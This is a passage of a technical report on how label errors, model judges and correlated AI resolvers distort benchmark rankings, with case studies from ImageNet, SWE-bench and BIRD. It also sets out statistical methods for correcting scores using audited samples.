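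A model judge that ranks today's systems well may not rank future ones well. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that researchers usually validate model judges on the systems that existed when the test was made, although the purpose of a test is to identify better ones. New systems may rely more on language models, which would make them more similar to the judge. The researchers recommend comparing individual labels as well as rankings, and reserving some models for judging so that no competing system uses them. A forecasting benchmark could follow the second suggestion by keeping its resolver's model family off the leaderboard, though models from different companies also share many errors.

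### Corrected labels in image recognition

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best-known check of human-made labels, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item. In ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition test, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. They agreed on a new label for 1,428 of these, and the researchers removed the other 1,488. The overall ranking of 34 image classifiers stayed largely the same after these changes.

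On the 1,428 relabelled images alone, NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The larger models had evidently learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes. Such errors can reverse a ranking, but these images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to outweigh the differences on the rest. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test.

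The way the researchers chose the images may exaggerate the reversal. The software used a ResNet-50 to find labels that looked wrong, so labelling mistakes that this model also made were less likely to reach the crowd workers. The relabelled images may therefore favour ResNet-50 and similar models.

The stable overall ranking is also less reassuring because most of the errors probably remained in the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample of images that the software had not flagged found problems with 16% of them. This suggests that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, more than three times the share that the crowd workers confirmed.

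*RePOPE* (2025), a later check of another image test, found that the effect on rankings depended on the measure. It corrects the labels of POPE, which tests whether models can tell if a given object appears in a picture. The rankings by precision (the share of a model's YES answers that are right) and recall (the share of objects present that it finds) stayed roughly the same. But some of the best models by F1, which combines the two, dropped to the bottom, including the 8B and 26B versions of InternVL2.5.

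A likely reason is that precision and recall mostly reflected how readily a model answered YES, which varies a lot between models and changes little with relabelling. Answering YES more often raises recall and lowers precision. These effects partly cancel in F1, so the models' F1 scores are closer together and the corrected labels affect their order more.

### Automated graders of code

SWE-bench gives coding agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests to check whether their solutions work. The tests act as the answer key, but they can pass faulty code if they are too lenient or reject working code if they are too strict.

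In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for lenient tests. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, reviewed suspicious results by hand, and fixed the program that reads the test logs. They found 345 wrong solutions that had passed on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Correcting these changed 18 of 44 leaderboard positions on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Most changes were small. No agent on Lite moved more than three places, and many of those that moved had been tied or within a point of each other.

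The correction affected first place on SWE-bench Verified. An Amazon agent had led with 55.0%, and an agent called devlo was second with 54.2%. The correction removed seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's, which left them tied at 53.6%.

A more aggressive check gave very different results. In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote solutions that looked plausible but were wrong, then wrote tests to catch them. One task required a program to convert a password to text before using it. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions passed without doing the conversion. Across the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing solutions, or about 20%.

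The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. The leader had been ahead by seven tasks, but it lost 83 and the runner-up lost 60.

With the tests from *UTBoost*, the same two agents had lost only five and three tasks respectively, and kept their places. A thorough check may therefore change a ranking that a light check left unchanged. But models wrote the tests in *SWE-ABS* and voted on which sample solutions were correct, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes.

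Both studies re-examined only solutions that had passed, whereas OpenAI's engineers looked at failures in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that were not in the task description. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed.

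OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions, presumably because they had seen this material in training. This makes the strict tests unfair, because a model that remembers the official solution may know the required name, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen the solution fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned the software's release notes, which described the required detail.

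OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review flagged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. OpenAI's two audits show that errors are common, but neither includes a corrected ranking, so they don't show which agents the errors helped.

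### A ranking that mostly fell apart

Among these cases, the rankings changed most in a test of database agents. The agents turn a plain-English question into an SQL database query, and software compares the result with that of a query written by people. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 498 examples from the BIRD benchmark and found errors in 52.8% of them (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*). In one, the official query ranked schools by enrolment from kindergarten upwards, although the question asked only about grades 1 to 12.

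The researchers chose 100 BIRD examples at random, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both the original and corrected versions. The agents moved five places on average. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh and OpenSearch-SQL from second to 11th, while CHESS rose from seventh and GenaSQL from sixth to tie for first. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32; like tau, it is 1 when the orders are identical.

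The errors didn't affect all agents equally. CHESS gained 26 correct answers and lost seven, which raised its score from 62% to 81%. In five cases, its query correctly counted each item once, while the official query counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. In two cases, it had made the same counting mistake as the official query, and it lost credit for both.

Correcting wrong labels explains only part of the movement in the rankings. The researchers also reworded 19 questions and changed other information that the agents could see, so some agents may have done better because the questions were clearer. With 100 examples, each one counts for one percentage point, and the exact order would probably be different on another sample. An AI reviewer that used OpenAI's o3 helped with the corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. If the reviewer was better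 at finding some kinds of error than others, the corrected key could still favour some agents.

### Asking the same judge again

A judge can change a ranking by being inconsistent or by having a lasting preference. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) helps to separate these effects. Four models each judged the same stored answers from ten models ten times, with settings meant to make the verdicts repeatable. Two of the ten models were also judges. On two of the three benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

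The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts in about 5% of repeated comparisons. Its verdicts varied on about one in eight Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

This randomness largely averaged out over hundreds of questions. The same model came first in all ten of Gemini's runs, and the top three and top five always had the same members. If two runs disagree on 5% of verdicts, a model's score on AlpacaEval's 805 questions should vary by about 0.6 percentage points from run to run, and the gap between two models by about 0.8. A three-point lead is therefore unlikely to be reversed. But Llama 4 Maverick led Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.3 points. By this calculation they should swap places in roughly a third of runs, and they did in four of ten.

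Consistency varied among the other judges. Only 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's Arena-Hard verdicts changed between runs, compared with 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In more than half of all pairs of Sonnet runs, the top three had different members.

Changing the judge altered the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, tau between two runs of the same judge averaged at least 0.90. Between different judges, it ranged from 0.87 for Gemini and Haiku down to 0.42 for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked about 13 of 45 pairs in opposite orders. Judges agreed more closely on AlpacaEval, where tau was between 0.87 and 0.96.

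Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings of models, mostly because a company sells one model as better than another or a public leaderboard ranks it higher. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because judges preferred different models, and two because a single judge was inconsistent. In the remaining two, every judge preferred the model expected to lose. There were no human labels to show whether the judges or the expectations were wrong.

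Self-bias may explain one of the disagreements. Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, but all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. The study also cut off some long answers, and the judges may have treated incomplete answers differently. Repeating the verdicts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a consistent preference would appear in every run whatever its cause.

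### Which positions move

The table gives the size of the change in each case and where in the ranking it occurred.

| Ranking | What changed | Overall order | Where it moved most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 search systems, TREC 2024 | Human labels replaced by a model's | Tau 0.89 | Top 20, tau 0.51 |
| 34 image classifiers, ImageNet | 6% of labels corrected or removed | Largely unchanged | Only on the relabelled images |
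| 45 coding agents, SWE-bench Verified | 169 passes withdrawn | 11 positions changed | Mostly neighbours, including first and second |
| 30 coding agents, SWE-bench Verified | 20% of passes withdrawn | 30 rank changes | First fell to fifth |
| 16 database agents, BIRD | 48 of 100 examples corrected | Spearman 0.32 | Throughout, by up to nine places |
| 10 chat models, Arena-Hard | Gemini replaced by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Tau 0.42 | Mainly the middle |

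In most of these cases, strong systems stayed above weak ones, and systems with similar scores changed places. The top positions on many leaderboards are unreliable because the best systems have similar scores. Closeness in score matters more than position, though. On Arena-Hard, the closely matched models were in the middle of the ranking, and the judges disagreed most there.

High positions carry an extra risk because the leaders are the systems most likely to have gained from errors in the answer key, a form of the winner's curse. Before the *SWE-ABS* correction, the top two coding agents were only seven tasks apart, and the new tests rejected 143 of their combined passes.

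The database agents are the main exception, probably because nearly half of their examples needed correcting. At that rate, errors can outweigh even large differences between agents. FutureSearch's estimated error rate of about 5% is much closer to ImageNet's, where the overall order held.

These studies probably overstate how often corrections change a ranking. Researchers are more likely to publish a check that moved the leader than one that changed nothing, and they tend to check benchmarks they already suspect. But the figures that show little change often come from long lists that include weak systems. FutureSearch ranked only five models, all from two leading companies, so a tau of 0.89 across 75 search engines is little evidence that its order would survive corrections. The top of the TREC ranking is a closer comparison.

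## Combining several resolvers

An operator who can't afford to have people check every label can ask several models each question and record the majority answer. Crowdsourcing projects have long done the same with paid workers. This helps more when the labellers make mistakes on different questions.

### Majority voting

Suppose three labellers are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.9³ = 72.9%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%). The majority is therefore right on 97.2% of questions, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. All three agree on 73% of questions, and about one in 730 of those unanimous answers is wrong.

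Now suppose that half of each labeller's errors are on questions that all three get wrong, while the other half remain independent. Each labeller is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 94.2% of the time. About 5.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, more than 40 times the rate when all errors are independent. More labellers of the same kind would help a little, but the majority could never be right on more than 95% of questions, because every labeller gets the other 5% wrong.

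### Learning which labellers to trust

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, and according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), it is now widely used in crowdsourcing. The method uses the current best guess at the answers to estimate how often each labeller is wrong, then uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

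The table describes two invented sets of ten questions. In both, labeller A is right on all ten, while B and C are each right on six. The sets differ in how often B and C are wrong together.

| Pattern of answers | Errors mostly separate | Errors often shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree (and are right) | 3 questions | 5 questions |
| Only A disagrees (A is right) | 1 | 3 |
| Only B disagrees (B is wrong) | 3 | 1 |
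| Only C disagrees (C is wrong) | 3 | 1 |

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that each labeller has a single error rate and that YES and NO are equally likely at the start. The full method estimates how common each answer is, and it estimates separate error rates for questions whose true answer is YES and those whose true answer is NO.

The method uses the majority answers as its first guess. When the errors are mostly separate, A disagrees with the majority on one question in ten, and B and C on three each, so their estimated error rates are 10%, 30% and 30%. Suppose A answered YES on the question where it disagreed with both B and C. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the truth is YES, meaning only A was right, and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if the truth is NO. The chance of YES is therefore 0.081/(0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, and the method correctly overrules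 the majority. Another round raises the chance to 75%.

When B and C often share errors, A disagrees with the majority three times and the others once each. A, the best labeller, now has an estimated error rate of 30%, while B and C, the two poor ones, have 10% each. On the three questions where A stands alone, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007 for A's answer and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 for the answer B and C share, so the wrong answer is rated 97% likely. Repeating the steps once raises A's estimated error rate to 35%.

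The failure comes from the assumption that labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed. Under that assumption, two labellers who often agree must both be accurate. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that knowing each labeller's accuracy doesn't fix this. In their three-judge example, a method that assumes independence assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even when given each judge's correct accuracy. They also prove that in some cases where every judge is better than chance, the method's error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges vote. Their alternative also estimates which judges tend to vote together, and it did better than the older methods on three real data sets.

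### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey sampling converts shared errors into a number of lost votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. The result equals $k$ when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. As $k$ grows, it approaches $1/\phi$.

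| Judges | $\phi$ = 0.20 | $\phi$ = 0.391 | $\phi$ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The middle column uses the correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes.

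All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Some of the errors on the 51 items are debatable, because 36 of those items came from the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

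The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality were predicted to reach about 94% by majority vote. On two related data sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because an operator without the reference answers wouldn't know which model to pick. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority on the main data set (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on one of the others (89.5% against 88.7%). Even weighting the models by their measured accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points on the main data set.

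Choosing models from different companies didn't make them much more independent. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar result with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two chatbot answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

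Adding weaker models to a panel can make its errors less alike without making its answers more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones and got 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three above. But the larger panel's majority was right slightly less often on the same 400 pairs, at 91.5%. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did best. The number of effective votes is therefore useful as a caution against reading too much into agreement, but it is a poor guide to which panel to use.

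Three resolvers answering 1,500 questions don't give a benchmark 4,500 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues drew panels of 100 pairs from one category and counted each of ten judges' votes separately, 79% of the panels showed a significant difference between the two sets of answers, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

These studies concern judges, not resolvers. Resolvers' errors could be more independent than judges' errors if each resolver does its own search, or less independent if the evidence is missing from the web.

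### Three models on Kalshi questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tests panels of AI models on actual resolution, using 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The three resolvers were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the results tables.

| Method | Share of questions resolved correctly |
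|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.11% |

Three independent resolvers with this accuracy would have reached about 91%. The weighted vote resolved 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek. The paper calls the gain significant, but the tests it reports compare only the combined methods with one another. The questions also overlap, because many of the 703 markets they come from appear twice.

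Voting helped so little because the models' errors were correlated, with coefficients of 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three models read the same search results, so voting couldn't recover an answer that was missing from those pages. Stronger models, or resolvers that search separately, might do better, so this result is weak evidence about a panel of current research agents.

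Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The paper attributes the poor result of debate to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but these counts don't support that as the main cause. The OpenAI model lost a net ten questions, so it must have been right only about 75% of the time before the debate, compared with 82% when it worked alone. The two set-ups used differently worded prompts, which may explain most of the gap. The experiment does show that the debate didn't improve the answers, since the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

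### Keeping only the unanimous answers

Agreement did help identify more reliable labels. When the three models gave the same answer, it was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split two to one. Unanimous answers with an average stated confidence above 0.91 covered 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of them were right.

The majority vote produced about 203 wrong labels, of which 114 came from unanimous votes and 89 from split votes. If people had resolved every split question perfectly, nearly 10% of all labels would still have been wrong. The stricter rule leaves only 12 wrong labels among 563, but an operator needs another way to settle the remaining 626 questions.

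Dropping those questions would take little work, but it would change what the benchmark measures. The Kalshi models disagreed on 24% of politics questions and 13% of sports questions, so a filter based on agreement would remove nearly twice as large a share of the politics questions as of the sports ones. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions on each subject. Agent A leads by ten percentage points on politics and agent B leads by eight on sports, so A leads by one point overall. If the filter keeps 150 politics questions and 320 sports questions, and the leads on each subject stay the same, B leads by more than two points overall, even if every remaining label is correct.

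Within a subject, the filter removes many of the questions on which an agent that does well with scarce evidence would stand out, as does FutureSearch's screening for questions that an agent can resolve. An operator who scores only the unanimous questions should describe the result as a ranking on well-documented events, or check whether the ranking holds on a random sample of the discarded questions.

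### The FutureSearch resolvers

FutureSearch kept the 131 questions (8.7%) on which its three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed and used Claude Opus 4.5 to resolve them. Claude's answer matched the Gemini majority 74% of the time when there was one, so it differed from the majority on at most about 34 questions, roughly 2% of the set. Bosse and colleagues don't report how often Claude's answer was correct when it differed.

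The two agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other 70 times. Each disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, 100 to 102 times. So the third agent was the odd one out in about half of the split votes, compared with the one-third expected if the prompt made no difference. Changing the prompt evidently produced some variety, but it is unknown whether it produced better labels, because a prompt can also create disagreement by making one agent worse.

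Three copies of one model provide a weak check. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their random seed. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and including the second version in a panel added only 0.11 effective votes. The FutureSearch copies were trained identically. If their errors correlated at 0.6, which is only a guess, the three would be worth about 1.4 effective votes.

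Copies of a model disagree mostly where its behaviour is unstable, such as when one search finds a page that another misses. If the model has a consistent habit, all three copies will follow it, as they did on the Venezuelan sanctions question. The Gemini agents also never chose annulment, so any flawed question they agreed on stayed in the benchmark.

Unanimity on the other 1,368 questions therefore can't show how many have wrong labels or whether those errors favour an agent on the leaderboard.

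Replacing two of the Gemini copies with models from other companies would stop one model from supplying all three regular votes, though the evidence from judges suggests that the gain in independence might be modest. Using different search tools may matter more. A resolver from any company might find a listing that ordinary web searches miss if it can use the search form on a government website.

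### More labels or more questions

Even when extra votes improve the labels, the money may be better spent on extra questions. FutureSearch paid for three lookups on each of 1,499 questions, which would have been enough to label nearly 4,500 questions once each. Dorner and Hardt proved that labelling more questions once each is better for comparing two yes/no classifiers when the budget is large enough. As of the April 2026 revision of their paper, they had not proved this for every budget, but a numerical search over more than four billion combinations found no exception.

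The intuition is a contest between a larger lead and a smaller amount of noise. When each label is right with probability $q$, independent errors shrink the better classifier's expected lead by the factor $2q-1$. A majority of three independent labels restores part of that lead, multiplying it by

$$1+2q(1-q)$$

Voting multiplies the expected lead by at most 1.5, a limit it approaches when the labels are barely better than guesses. Asking three times as many questions leaves the expected lead unchanged but makes it $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, times as large relative to sampling noise. At 95% label accuracy, asking more questions has an even larger advantage, because voting increases the lead by only 9.5%.

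That argument compares approximate bounds, but the proof uses a more exact theorem about how quickly the chance of picking the worse classifier falls as the test grows. The proof allows label errors to depend on the classifiers' answers, provided that labels are at least as accurate when only the better classifier is right as when only the worse one is. It also assumes that repeated labelling does not help unusually much on the questions where the better classifier is right.

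Dorner and Hardt's exception for expensive questions partly applies to FutureSearch, because it kept only about one in nine of the questions it drafted. Extra labels can also be worthwhile for measuring a classifier's exact accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover questions with more than two possible answers, or schemes like FutureSearch's that add another label only after a disagreement.

It also doesn't cover the Brier score, where adding questions doesn't remove the advantage that random errors give to cautious forecasters. That advantage was 0.006 at a 5% error rate in the earlier example of a bold and a cautious agent. Taking the majority of three independent labels would cut the error rate to 0.7% and the advantage to about 0.001. Paying for cleaner labels may therefore be justified in a forecasting benchmark even when it would not be in a test scored by accuracy.

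Extra votes can sometimes also help with the most important exception, errors that favour the worse agent. Suppose two agents disagree on 200 questions, of which the better agent gets 110 right and the worse one 90. Labels are right 85% of the time on the first group and 95% on the second. With one label per question, the better agent's expected lead is

$$(2\times0.85-1)\times110-(2\times0.95-1)\times90=77-81=-4$$

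The worse agent is expected to finish four questions ahead, and a longer test of the same kind would make that result more certain. A majority vote of three independent labels per question raises label accuracy in the two groups to 93.9% and 99.3%, and the better agent would then be expected to lead by about eight questions. Voting works here because it removes more errors from the group that had more of them.

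But this requires each new label to have an independent chance of being right. Dorner and Hardt point out that voting has no benefit if some questions always get the right label and others always get the wrong one. If a resolver misses a sanctions notice because no news site reported it, it will probably miss the notice on every attempt. If all the errors in the example were of this kind, the worse agent would stay four questions ahead no matter how many labels each question got. Correcting the order would require labels from someone who doesn't miss the same information, such as a person who searches the original government records.

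## Correcting a ranking with a sample of checked labels

Having a person check every answer would defeat the purpose of automation, but checking even a sample can make the scores on the whole benchmark more accurate. The sample provides estimates of how often the resolver is wrong and which agents its mistakes favour. A statistical correction then applies these estimates to the unchecked questions. Corrections differ mainly in what they assume about the mistakes.

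### Inverting known error rates

The oldest correction comes from medical screening. A test that misses some sick people and raises some false alarms gives the wrong share of sick people in a population, but anyone who knows both error rates can work back to the right share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this method, the Rogan-Gladen formula, to models that grade answers. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and an agent passes on a share $\hat p$ of questions, the agent's estimated accuracy is

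$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. An agent with a true accuracy of 60% passes on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of questions, and the formula gives back the true accuracy, (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 60%. When a resolver's errors are unrelated to the agents, the acceptance and rejection rates both equal $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the resolver's error rate. At a 5% error rate, the formula corrects a recorded accuracy of 77% to 80%.

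The surrogate scoring rules of Liu and Chen do the same for probability forecasts. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are again the resolver's rates of missed and false events, and $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ are the Brier penalties for a forecast $p$ when the outcome is YES and NO, the corrected penalties are

$$\text{label YES: }\frac{(1-r_0)S(p,1)-r_1S(p,0)}{1-r_0-r_1}\qquad \text{label NO: }\frac{(1-r_1)S(p,0)-r_0S(p,1)}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

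For example, suppose the resolver misses 10% of real events and never reports one that didn't happen. A forecast of 70% still gets a penalty of 0.49 when the label is NO, but its penalty when the label is YES drops from 0.09 to 0.046. If the event happens, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.09, the same as with correct labels. The lower penalty on recorded events offsets the higher penalty on events the resolver missed.

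This would remove the advantage that random errors give to cautious agents, but the operator has to know the error rates. If an audit finds one missed event among 29, the true miss rate could be from 0.8% to 17%. For two agents whose forecasts averaged 70% and 50% on the events that happened, the correction to the gap between their scores could be from 0.001 to 0.020. Liu and Chen also estimate error rates from how often several reports agree, without checked labels. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this assumes that errors are independent, and models' errors generally aren't.

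### When error rates differ by agent

With the same pair of error rates for every agent, the Rogan-Gladen formula divides the gap between any two agents' scores by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's J. If the judge is better than chance, J is positive, so the formula can't correct a wrong order and only makes the gaps look larger.

In the earlier example with 50 wrong labels among 1,000, agent A was right 800 times and agent B 780 times, but the key put B ahead by 800 to 790. Correcting both scores for the same 5% error rate gives B 83.3% and A 82.2%, so B's false lead grows from 1.0 to 1.1 points. Recovering the true scores requires separate error rates for each agent's right and wrong answers. The key marks 96% of A's right answers as right and 90% of its wrong answers as wrong, compared with 98% and 84% for B.

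Surrogate scores can change the ranking of agents, because the correction depends on each forecast. But they require the resolver's errors to be unrelated to the forecasts among questions with the same true outcome, so they too fail when the resolver and an agent miss the same events.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the corrections on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

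| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered (PPI++), separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33 points in the table, a clear result in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the judge's J did not differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the two were nearly tied. These judges were poor, whereas a resolver that is right on 95% of questions has a J of about 0.9, so a shared correction would widen a false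 gap by only about a tenth.

### Adding the average discrepancy

Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, doesn't assume that errors affect all agents alike. The operator scores everyone on all the recorded labels, then adds the average amount by which the checked labels changed the result. For a comparison of two agents, let $g_i$ be the difference between their scores on question $i$ under the recorded label, and $g_i^*$ the difference under the checked one. With $N$ questions and $n$ checks, the corrected gap is

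$$\hat G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}}(g_i^{*}-g_i)$$

If the audit sample is random and the checks are right, this estimate is correct on average whatever caused the errors, including when they favour one agent. When the audited questions are separate from the other $N$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g^{*}-g)}{n}$$

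The first term reflects chance in which questions the benchmark contains, and the second reflects chance in which of those questions the auditor checked. Adding more model-resolved questions reduces only the first term.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. A refinement, PPI++, gives the recorded labels less weight when they are poor, and for right/wrong marks it is as precise as any such method can be. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it stays valid when the checked questions come from a different set with a different share of right answers. An operator who audits a random sample of the benchmark's own questions doesn't have that problem, so prediction-powered inference seems the better choice here.

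### What 100 checks can settle

Suppose an auditor checks 100 questions and finds two wrong labels, and two agents' forecasts differed by 30 percentage points on both of those questions. The discrepancy is 0.6 on those two questions, which is twice the difference between the forecasts, and zero on the other 98. Its standard deviation across the 100 questions is about 0.085. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives the correction a standard error of about 0.0085, or 0.0082 after adjusting for the sample being drawn from a set of 1,500 questions.

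GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini in the FutureSearch ranking was 0.006. If both errors had favoured GPT-5, the correction would be −0.012 and Mini would move ahead by 0.006. If they had favoured different agents, the correction would be zero. In both cases the 95% interval extends about 0.016 on each side, so 100 checks, which take about 22 hours, aren't enough to settle the order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5 is closer to being settled, at about 1.8 standard errors.

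The auditor would have to check about 520 of the 1,500 questions, which would take 113 hours, for a lead of 0.006 to be twice the standard error of the correction. That would show only which model did better on these particular questions. Accounting also for chance in which questions were selected, based on FutureSearch's resampling results, would require checking nearly 1,000 questions, which would take about 210 hours.

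If an audit finds no errors, the formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. The operator should instead use the upper limit for the error rate, which is 3.6% after 100 checks without an error.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

Likelihood methods jointly estimate the agent's accuracy and the judge's two error rates by finding the values that make the observed marks most probable. They are about as precise as PPI++ when there are many checked labels, but when there are few, the estimated error rates can be implausible and distort the accuracy estimate.

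*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the drift by restricting each error rate to a range estimated from the checked labels, normally the middle 75% of its plausible values. If an audit found one missed event among 29, the miss rate would be restricted to between about 2% and 12%. Checking more labels narrows the range.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe chatbot answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Checking roughly ten more labels per hundred would have a similar effect. Estimating separate rates for answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when checked labels were scarce.

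In exchange, the estimate can be biased if the true rate lies outside the range. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate of one model at a time and don't test whether the bounds improve rankings. The method uses right/wrong marks, so applying it to Brier scores would require adapting it.

### The factor-two limit

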